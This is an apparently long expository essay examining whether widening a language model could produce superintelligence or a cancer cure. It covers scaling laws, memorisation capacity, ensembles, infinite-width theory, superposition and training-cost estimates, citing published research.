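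Repetition is a bigger obstacle than storage capacity. A finding that appears in one obscure paper would come up far fewer than 1,000 times in training. Going through the whole literature 1,000 times would take about 270 trillion tokens, 18 times the 15 trillion that Morris and colleagues give for training a recent model with 8 billion parameters. Junk text adds to the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed facts with seven times as much junk and presented each fact 100 times, the models' capacity for the facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

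Learning what people have written about cancer therefore takes careful training but not extreme width. If one of the papers on cancer described a cure, a network of ordinary size could learn it.

### A cure that nobody has written down

The training loss measures only how well a network's weights fit the examples. Imagine two networks that differ only in how they complete a sentence about which drug would cure a certain cancer, one with the right compound and the other with a wrong one. If nothing in the training data bears on the choice, both networks have the same loss, so training doesn't favor the right one. With a million candidate compounds, an arbitrary guess would be right about one time in a million. Widening the network adds many more possible settings of the weights, right and wrong, but no evidence about which are right.

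Picking one compound out of a million takes 20 bits. A network could store that in about ten parameters, but training would have to get the information from the data. Training can work out what the data imply, but it can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. Whether it could find a cure depends heavily on how much of the answer is already implicit in what people have measured and written down.

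Even if the data do imply the answer, ordinary training can discourage a model from giving it. For each token, the loss is

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose every text about some cancer names the standard drug, but a model has somehow identified a better one. If the model divides its probability evenly between the two, its loss is 1 bit each time the drug is named, compared with zero for a model that puts all its probability on the standard drug. Training therefore pushes a model towards what the author would have written, including the author's mistakes.

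This leads to an argument that there is a ceiling on what language models can learn, or at least that progress will slow past the human level. The training text includes work by people of all abilities, so a model can learn to write like the best of them. A very large model might produce in a single pass polished text that would take a team of people weeks. But there is no text by authors far more intelligent than any human. To learn to write like such an author, the model would need examples, perhaps as many as in its original training, and something would have to produce them. Training on a smaller set, according to this argument, mostly brings out abilities the model already has or adds narrow new ones. That claim is based on experience with past models and has not been proved.

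The argument is incomplete because much of human writing records events that the author didn't control. For example, the numbers in the results section of a biology paper depend on what the cells did. A model can predict those numbers better by understanding cells better, and the loss doesn't limit it to the author's level of understanding. However, tokens that report such results are a small part of all text, and random variation makes many of them unpredictable for any model.

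A model might also combine findings that no one has read together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found some benefit. Forty million papers form 800 trillion pairs, far more than people could compare. Most pairs would yield nothing useful, and any link a model proposed would still be a hypothesis, but a network could go beyond its sources this way without any new data.

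Reinforcement learning more directly removes the pressure to imitate people. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Human ability then doesn't limit the model, because it no longer has to match what a person would write. AlphaGo Zero was able to learn this way because the rules of Go determine the winner. A computer can also check a formal proof or run tests on a program.

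In cancer research, the checker is usually an experiment. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to train, and a million two-week experiments run one after another would take 38,000 years. Laboratories can run many at once, but each costs money. A computer model of the cell could score attempts much faster, but training would then also reward answers that exploit the cell model's errors.

### A drug prediction from a 27-billion-parameter model

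In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced a cancer prediction that went somewhat beyond recall. It came from C2S-Scale, a language model trained partly on measurements of single cells. In *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) write each measurement as a "cell sentence", an ordered list of the names of the cell's active genes. They trained on more than a billion tokens of cell data, biological text and notes about the samples, and their largest model has 27 billion parameters.

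The immune system overlooks many tumours because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would increase this display, called antigen presentation, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The researchers had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one based on patients' tumours with some immune activity and the other on isolated cells without it. Between 10 and 30% of the drugs it picked out had known links to the effect.

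One that didn't was silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2. The model predicted a strong effect in the first setting and almost none in the second. The researchers then tested the drug on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. The two together raised antigen presentation by roughly 50%.

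According to Azizi and Perozzi, nobody had previously reported that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation. If so, the model can't simply have recalled it. But the drug already existed, and the researchers supplied the goal and the list of candidates. Choosing one drug out of 4,000 takes about 12 bits of information. The announcement gives laboratory results for only this drug, so we can't tell how often the model's other predictions would have succeeded. An increase in antigen presentation in cultured cells also falls far short of showing that the drug can treat cancer, let alone cure it.

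The case offers some evidence that scale helps. Azizi and Perozzi write that their smaller models "could not resolve this context-dependent effect", and they suggest that the ability emerged with size. They don't give the smaller models' scores, so it's hard to judge how sharp the difference was. The larger model also had more parameters overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

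Yale researchers went on to study the mechanism and test further predictions. Google's *CellGemma* introduces a successor one-sixth the size of the 27-billion-parameter model. It was the only model in Google's comparison to beat a simple average on all 32 tests of predicted gene activity. Google credits three design choices: a separate token for each human gene, added information about drugs' molecular structure and about protein networks, and training to predict only the genes whose activity departs from the average response. The result suggests that a well-chosen training target can make up for having far fewer parameters, but it doesn't prove that the smaller model is better, because the announcement doesn't include the older model's score on these tests.

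In another test, also in cell cultures, researchers used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells vulnerable to CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack a chosen target. The cancer cells had too little of the target on their surface. CellGemma ranked drugs that might increase it, and several did. With the help of these drugs, the CAR T cells eliminated cancer cells that they could not eliminate on their own.

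### Why experiments remain necessary

A larger network can't recover information that the instruments missed. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology company, describes a study of more than 2,000 combinations of model designs, tasks and levels of noise. Performance depended on the quality of the measurements as well as on the size of the model and the amount of data. RNA molecules show which genes are active in a cell, but many current methods detect fewer than half of them. The head of the Arc Institute, a research organisation, said in a joint announcement with the company Tahoe Therapeutics that good data on how cells respond to drugs and other interventions are still scarce. The partners plan to measure 120 million cells across 225,000 combinations of drug and patient. Both companies have a commercial interest in promoting better data, but CellGemma's progress at a smaller size fits their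 claims.

Clinical trials are also hard to avoid because a drug's safety and effectiveness depend on how it behaves in many different bodies over months or years. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is still a 5% chance that no patient in a trial of 3,000 will die from it. Measuring five-year survival takes five years, however quickly a network identifies the drug.

A good model can reduce the number of failures. If one candidate in 1,000 works and a model's shortlist raises this to one in ten, a laboratory has to test about ten candidates for each success instead of a thousand. It still has to test those ten, because the model's confidence alone can't show which of them works.

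### Does spare width encourage memorising?

Lunt argued that a wide network has little reason to form general ideas because it has room to memorise. Morris and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on passages from the web. When a model could store the whole set of passages, it mostly memorised them one by one. Its predictions on new text started to improve once the set exceeded its capacity. They suggest this may be because a full model has to save space by storing what different passages have in common, and Lunt had said much the same about people.

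But a network that can memorise may still go on to generalise. Song and Ye tested this with division on a clock face with a prime number of hours. They trained two-layer transformers of widths from 10 to 1,000 on half the possible problems and tested them on the other half. A network can reliably answer problems it hasn't seen only if it has learned the rule.

The smallest networks learned neither half. Somewhat larger ones learned both halves at about the same time, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training half. The widest networks memorised the training half first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye explain that the order depends on whether a network memorises faster than it learns the rule, and that memorising speeds up more as networks grow. On their fitted curve, a network whose training data would fill half its capacity takes about 3,100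 passes to memorise an equivalent set of random answers, while one five times larger takes about 37. Each doubling of the parameters cut the time needed to learn the rule by roughly half.

More data changed the outcome. A clock with more hours gives more possible problems, and when the number of hours was a prime of 193 or above, none of the widths Song and Ye tried produced networks that memorised first in all ten runs. Width alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network memorises. But these were small networks learning a single arithmetical rule, and the comparisons of different depths were inconclusive, so the experiments don't show whether a deep network of equal size would have behaved differently.

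Lunt also suspected that a wide model stores the same idea separately in each field. Allen-Zhu and Li have some evidence against this. They had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, and the networks trained on the rewrites still stored almost 2 bits of facts per parameter. The rate would have fallen sharply if a network had kept a separate copy of each fact for each rewrite. But recognising one person's birthday in 40 wordings is much easier than recognising that psychology and software testing rely on the same principle, so Lunt could still be right about abstract ideas.

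Whether a language model has spare room depends on its size relative to its training text. At about 4 bits per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model with 8 billion parameters come to some 7,500 bits per parameter, around 2,000 times what it could store. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 7 bits per parameter, only about twice its capacity. Lunt's complaint therefore fits GPT-3 better than the smaller model, and would fit his extremely wide model better still. Trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, a network with more than about 17 trillion parameters would have room to memorise all of them. Song and Ye's results suggest that it might still learn general rules afterwards, but more width without more data would make memorising the easier way to reduce the loss.

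## Does performance level off when only width grows?

Performance levels off if only width grows and the amount of training text stays the same, at least when measured by loss, the prediction error that training reduces. As the network widens, its loss falls more and more slowly and approaches a value above zero. That value varies with the amount of text, the training method and probably the number of layers.

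### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. Researchers usually interpret it as the unpredictability of language, since nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The formula counts parameters without distinguishing width from depth.

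Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the data. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents made the predictions worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

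These losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A loss of 1.8172 nats corresponds to choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

### The floor for a fixed amount of text

When N grows and D stays fixed, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^b. For 15 trillion tokens, this limit is 1.849. For 300 trillion, a widely cited estimate of all public human-written text, it is 1.828.

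| Parameters | Loss with 15 trillion tokens | Loss with 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 1.908 | 1.887 |
| 1.75 trillion | 1.875 | 1.854 |
| 17.5 trillion | 1.861 | 1.840 |
| 175 trillion | 1.854 | 1.833 |
| Unlimited | 1.849 | 1.828 |

The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.033, the next by 0.015 and the one after that by 0.007. More text can help a small model more than any amount of extra size. If the formula applied to GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, making the model infinitely large would lower its loss by 0.06, while keeping its size and training it on 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.10.

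Hoffmann and colleagues tested this trade-off by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, which means that growing the network alone is inefficient.

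The formula's general shape is more reliable than its exact predictions. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the difference between the two floors, and the original estimate of E was 0.12 lower than the corrected one. The formula also fits worst when there are few tokens per parameter, as there would be for an extremely wide model. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula could explain. With 15 trillion tokens, any network of more than about 38 trillion parameters would fall below that ratio.

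Adding the terms together may be part of the problem, because it makes the penalty for having less text the same for every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this penalty grows with size in models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) reports a formula in which size and text interact. On one collection of training runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds. If the penalty also grows with size in much larger models, a shortage of text would harm a very wide network's performance more than the table suggests.

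### Loss and ability

The formula describes loss, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an expert insight, and a model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from one in 1,000 to near certainty. If its predictions for the other tokens don't change, its average loss falls by only 0.0007. A tiny improvement in a network close to the floor might therefore reflect a valuable new ability, but it might equally well come from predicting commas better.

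This makes it hard to infer a limit on intelligence from a floor in the loss. A steady fall in loss also doesn't guarantee progress on the rare tokens that matter for curing cancer.

### How far the supply of text stretches

Companies can lower the floor by finding more text, but the supply grows slowly. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text in size between 2026 and 2032. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year text on the web grows by 3% and the computing power used for training grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computing power.

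The simplest way to use the extra computing power is to train on the same text for several epochs, or complete passes. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but the gains faded quickly after that. Counting all four epochs as new text would lower the floor for 15 trillion tokens from 1.849 to 1.836.

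Villalobos and colleagues also suggest using text written by models, learning from fields where data are plentiful, and developing training methods that get more out of each token. Research on these methods has since produced the clearest experiments on the effect of size alone.

### Unlimited computing power and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University came closest to testing the effect of size alone. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens of web pages and asked how low the loss on new text could go with no limit on computing power. Their models had 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

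They began with standard practice, choosing the best number of epochs and the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each model. Too many epochs caused overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to others. The loss on new text rose while the loss on the training text kept falling. Extra parameters had a similar effect. The model with 1.4 billion did worse than the one with 600 million, so performance declined with size rather than leveling off. The lowest loss with standard training was 3.75.

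Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The usual setting is 0.1, but the two largest models needed 3.2. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each size, larger models always did better. The results followed the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

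with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the size roughly halves the distance to 3.43. On this curve, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the limit, and one ten times larger is within 0.004. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

They then used the computing power to train several models of 300 million parameters separately and average their predictions, instead of enlarging one model. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a lower loss than the limit for a single model.

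| Use of unlimited computing power | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| One ever larger model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

All but the first of these figures are extrapolations. The settings that suited a large ensemble used more epochs and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more than it would have if trained to be used alone.

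Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation for why averaging works. An example often has several features that would each be enough to get the right answer. A single network tends to learn one of them, but separately trained networks happen to learn different ones, so their average can use them all.

An ensemble is also very close to a single wide network. Three networks of width 768, placed side by side with every connection between them set to zero and their outputs averaged, form one network of width 2,304, apart from details such as how layers rescale their values. A single wide network could therefore represent nearly the same function as the ensemble. The limit of 3.43 must come mainly from the solution training reaches when all the weights adjust together, and only secondarily, if at all, from what a wide network can represent. This is the difference between Lunt's first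 claim and his second.

A small model can even reach a lower loss than the limit for an infinitely large one. Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. When the generated text came from a single model of the same size, the new model still reached about 3.43. Earlier researchers had found that training on a model's own output could make models worse, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture. The generated text helps a network learn more of what the original text already implies, though it adds no new observations of the world.

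These methods stretch a fixed supply of text by a limited amount. Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 2.29 times as much text to match an infinitely large single model, and 5.17 times as much to match the best combination of size and ensembles. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that these factors stay about the same as the text grows. Besides reaching a lower loss, the best ensemble beat the best standard model by an average of 9% on three simple tests of science and everyday reasoning.

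The experiments have limitations that matter for Lunt's claim. A present-day training set of 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times larger than the one in the main experiments, and each estimated limit rests on only a few models. The models also differ in more than width. From smallest to largest, they have 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers and widths of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048. The largest is twice as wide as the next but has a third fewer layers, a difference Kim and colleagues noticed only after running most of their experiments. They suspect that having fewer layers contributed to its poor result under standard training, although it still beat the 24-layer model when trained with strong weight decay.

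### Later experiments with scarce text

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used 100 million tokens and asked how best to divide a limited computing budget. They started from a recent version of the scaling law that adds a penalty for overfitting:

P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs, and the other letters except N are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for a single epoch. When text is repeated, the penalty grows with the size of the network and shrinks as the supply of text grows, so enlarging the network reduces one part of the loss and increases another.

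When Baron and colleagues used an earlier recipe, which kept weight decay and learning rate the same for all sizes, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at 10^19 arithmetic operations and then rose with more compute. Adjusting the settings to the model's size and the number of epochs lowered the loss and delayed the rise, but a single model still got worse at larger compute budgets. Kim and colleagues had seen no such rise. They had searched for the best settings separately at each size, whereas Baron and colleagues predicted them from smaller runs, and the predictions may have been less accurate so far outside the tested range.

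Adding ensembles removed the reversal. The loss fell below 3.20 at 10^20 operations. In the best allocation, the size of each model and the number of epochs grew quickly at first and then approached fixed values, while a growing share of the additional computing power went into training more ensemble members. By this measure, a bigger network eventually becomes a poor use of computing power, even though more computing power still helps.

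Other researchers have looked for ways to get similar benefits with less computation. *q0* (2026) replaces separately trained members with copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Xu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies of that text with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the models to rely on memorised details. They estimate that this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The benefit was greater for larger models.

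### What happens at infinite width

Mathematicians have also studied infinitely wide networks directly, and their results depend on how the weights and the training steps change with width. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

g(x) = (1/√n) [a₁f(w₁·x) + a₂f(w₂·x) + … + a_n f(w_n·x)]

At the start, the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel. Dividing by √n keeps the output at a moderate size. But it also reduces each unit's influence on the output, so a training step moves the weights w₁, w₂ and so on by only about 1/√n. The output can still change substantially, because each of the n units contributes a change of about 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n, and these add up to about 1. In a network a million units wide, each unit moves by only about a thousandth, and in the infinite limit the units do not move at all.

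A unit's response to the input is called a feature, and in this limit the features stay as random as they were at the start of training. The trained network in effect compares a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) explains that neither this scheme nor the standard one lets an infinitely wide network learn features, although practical networks do learn them. A network that kept its random features would have the subject-specific keys found in a trained feed-forward layer only by chance.

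In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) showed that a different scheme, which they call the maximal-update parameterisation, avoids this. In the one-layer example, the scheme divides by n instead of √n and makes the training steps n times larger. Each unit then moves by about 1 at any width, and the output still changes by about 1. In deeper networks, the scheme changes every table of weights as much as possible while keeping the outputs and the values inside the network from growing indefinitely with width. Every layer then keeps learning features, even at infinite width.

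Learning features doesn't prevent a plateau. As width grows under this scheme, a network approaches a limit, which is the infinitely wide network with the same depth, data and amount of training. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) note in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* that performance improves steadily with width as the network approaches this limit. But each increase in width brings less improvement as the limit gets closer. The choice of scheme changes the limit, and a network that has learned useful features can end up much better than one whose features stay random. A width plateau thus results partly from how people train the network, as Kim and colleagues' experiments with weight decay also suggest.

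### Why loss falls roughly as one over width

A more specific explanation for diminishing returns involves the vector that carries each token. In a space of m dimensions, only m directions can be perpendicular to one another. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 dimensions, but its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and language contains many more concepts than that. A model can fit them in by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one concept also produces a faint false signal for others.

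Wider vectors reduce the interference. If the directions spread out well, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m, where m is the width, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). At GPT-3's width, that is 0.009. The resulting error depends on the square of the overlap, which is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the error. Up to about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, or around 75 million at GPT-3's width.

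Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then recover the list. Some features occur more often than others, as words do. When the network stored only the most frequent features, the fall in loss depended on how rare the ignored features were. When it stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, and faster only if the frequencies dropped off very steeply.

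Actual language models come close to this pattern. Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the loss as

L = C/m^0.91 + a remainder that does not depend on model size

Liu, Liu and Gore inferred a similar exponent, 0.88, for the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Under the fitted formula, each doubling of the width removes a little under half of what is left of the first term, while the rest of the formula doesn't change. This gives the same kind of floor as the earlier scaling law, but with a possible reason for the shape of the curve. They conclude that growth in width is approaching its limits because further widening, though possible, is inefficient.

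Liu, Liu and Gore's account has gaps. They did not solve their small network mathematically, and it has no layers that use other tokens to process each token. They also trained it on fresh data at every step, so it can't overfit. This probably explains an apparent conflict over weight decay. They expect weight decay to hurt because it discourages overlapping directions, while Kim and colleagues needed a lot of it to stop large models from overfitting scarce text.

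### The part of the loss that width leaves behind

In the models that Liu, Liu and Gore examined, depth grew along with width, so the fitted curve does not show the effect of width alone. They suggest that the loss from finite size has two parts:

loss from size = (a part that falls with width) + (a part that falls with depth)

The first part of the loss comes from crowding too many concepts into each vector, and the second from having too few layers to process them. Liu, Liu and Gore don't know how the second part depends on depth. But if the split is right, widening a network without adding layers doesn't reduce the second part, so the loss levels off above the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Liu, Liu and Gore expect depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters.

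Bordelon and colleagues derived a formula with this kind of split for a simplified transformer. Its prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and it has to predict the output for a new input. After t training steps, with width w, depth ℓ and p examples in the prompt, the loss is

L = c₁/t^β₁ + c₂/w^β₂ + c₃/ℓ^β₃ + c₄/p^β₄

where the other letters are constants that depend on the data. Making w infinite removes only the second term. Longer training, more layers and longer prompts each reduce a different term, and none of them can make up for a floor set by another.

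Whether depth matters depends on the task. One layer is sufficient if all prompts draw their inputs from the same statistical pattern and each prompt is long enough. The network memorises the pattern during training and can then find the hidden rule in a single step, but it does badly if the pattern changes. Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks on prompts whose patterns varied at random, so memorising any one pattern didn't help. These networks had to work out the rule through successive corrections, one per layer, and more layers helped even when the prompts were infinitely long.

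In the simplified transformer, a shallow network memorises because memorising works on its training data, whereas Lunt attributed memorising to width. With more varied data, memorising no longer works, and a network that grows only in width stops improving at a level set by its number of layers.

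## What does it cost to make a network wider?

Doubling a transformer's width multiplies the computation needed to train it by about sixteen, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Making it ten times wider multiplies the computation by 10,000. These figures come from two rules of thumb, one for the number of parameters and the other for the amount of computation.

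### From width to arithmetic

Take a transformer with n layers and a model width of w. In each layer, attention uses four tables of weights with w rows and w columns, which makes 4w² weights. The two feed-forward tables connect w values to 4w values and back again, which adds 8w². Leaving out the vocabulary and some small items, the number of parameters is

N ≈ 12 × n × w²

For GPT-3, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion, almost exactly the published figure.

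In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a token costs 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens bring it to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on what GPT-3 implied for AI, gives the same amount in another unit: 3,640 days of work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second.

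Since the parameter count N grows with the square of the width, a network twice as wide has four times as many parameters and needs four times as much compute per token. Total training compute rises fourfold if the amount of text stays the same, and sixteenfold if the text also increases fourfold.

The table below applies these rules to GPT-3's 96 layers. In one pair of columns, text and parameters increase together, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In the other pair, the text stays fixed at 15 trillion tokens.

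| Width relative to GPT-3 | Parameters | FLOP, text in step | Cost | FLOP, fixed text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | $3.6 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 3.6 × 10^28 | $36 billion | 1.6 × 10^27 | $1.6 billion |
| 100 | 1,740 trillion | 3.6 × 10^32 | $360 trillion | 1.6 × 10^29 | $160 billion |
| 1,000 | 174,000 trillion | 3.6 × 10^36 | $3.6 million trillion | 1.6 × 10^31 | $16 trillion |

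The costs assume that a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $2 each. That run performed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 × 10^17 per dollar. Chips have improved since then, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The costs cover chip time for one successful run, but not salaries or failed experiments.

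Training a network 100 times as wide as GPT-3 would cost about three times the world's annual output if the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It would also need more than 100 times the estimated stock of public human text. If the amount of text stayed fixed, training would cost $160 billion, but most of the extra parameters would barely reduce the loss.

All of this assumes that the vectors widen along with the feed-forward layers. Lunt's figure of 49,152 is the width of the feed-forward interior, and engineers could widen that alone. The number of parameters would then grow roughly in proportion to the width. If the training text grew in proportion to the parameters, the training cost would grow roughly with the square of the width. A model with an interior 100 times as wide as GPT-3's would have 67 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and cost about $16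 billion to train. The model in Lunt's toy example, whose interior is a thousand times wider than its vectors, would have 29 trillion parameters at GPT-3's vector size and cost around $100 billion. But its vectors would be as crowded with overlapping concepts as GPT-3's are.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but companies rarely publish such figures. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI roughly estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

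Training the tenfold-wider network would take 73 times as much compute as training Grok 4. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (plausibly between fourfold and sixfold). At that rate, a training run this large would happen in early 2028. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Colossus 2 would need almost two years to train the network. Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could train it in nine months.

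The price is also close to what an AI company can afford. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, a $36 billion training run would use up most of a year's spending, and Anthropic also needs computing to serve its customers.

Colossus 2 would need 19,000 years to train the hundredfold-wider network if the amount of training text grew in step with it. Epoch AI estimates that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, limited first by electricity and then by chip manufacturing. This network needs 1,800 times as much compute. If the compute used in training kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in late 2033. But training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and eight years of such growth would turn Grok 4's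 $500 million into about $11 trillion. If companies instead waited for better chips, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the cost of training this network would fall to $10 billion after 26 years.

The trend may not last until 2030. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth can continue until 2030, but lists regulation, a change of mood among investors, and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons it might slow. Companies also don't always choose the biggest run they can afford. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more again.

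The cost of training accounts for nearly all of what makes a very wide network impossible. Running one would be more affordable than Lunt thought. At 2N operations per token, a 2,000-token answer would cost about $7 from the hundredfold-wider network and about $700 from the thousandfold-wider one. $700 is too much for an everyday question but very little for a cure for a disease. These prices assume that enough people use the network to keep its chips busy. The thousandfold-wider network would need more than two million H100 chips just to hold its weights at one byte each, so a lone user asking one question would pay far more.

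### How wide would be wide enough?

Lunt never says how wide his superintelligent network would be. Others have estimated how much compute a language model would need to match humans, and the two formulas can convert those estimates into widths for a 96-layer network.

Gwern's estimate starts from a scaling law for GPT-3 in which the loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in the same unit as the 3,640 above. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73. Gwern guessed that a person predicting the same text would have about half that loss, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match it. That is 7 × 10^29 FLOP, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020 and would now cost about $700 billion, at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. With 20 tokens per parameter, this compute would train a network 21 times as wide as GPT-3.

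The estimate depends on the guess that people have half of GPT-3's loss. Gwern found no human scores for the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on, pieced the ratio together from other tests, and called the extrapolation irresponsible. Another problem is that the formula behind the estimate sets no lower limit on loss. The corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts GPT-3's loss at about 2.01 and the lowest possible loss at 1.82, so no amount of compute would halve GPT-3's loss. The two formulas describe different collections of text, but they can't both be right about what happens at enormous scale. Even if Gwern's guess is correct, a network that predicts text as well as people do is some way short of superintelligence.

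Epoch AI published a more careful approach in 2023, called the "Direct Approach". *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains the idea with a trained judge who reads a text and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model's predictions are slightly off, every token gives the judge a little evidence. The average evidence per token is the model's excess loss, the part of its loss above the floor E, so over k tokens the evidence adds up to k times the excess loss. A model that can fool the judge for k tokens must be able to do whatever people do when they write texts of that length, including the reasoning.

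A simplified calculation shows how the answer depends on the length of the text. It assumes the judge is still unsure as long as the total evidence is below one nat, and uses the corrected formula with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Length of text that passes | Excess loss allowed per token | FLOP | Width relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 3 × 10^30 | 30 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 770 |
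| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 6 × 10^41 | 20,000 |

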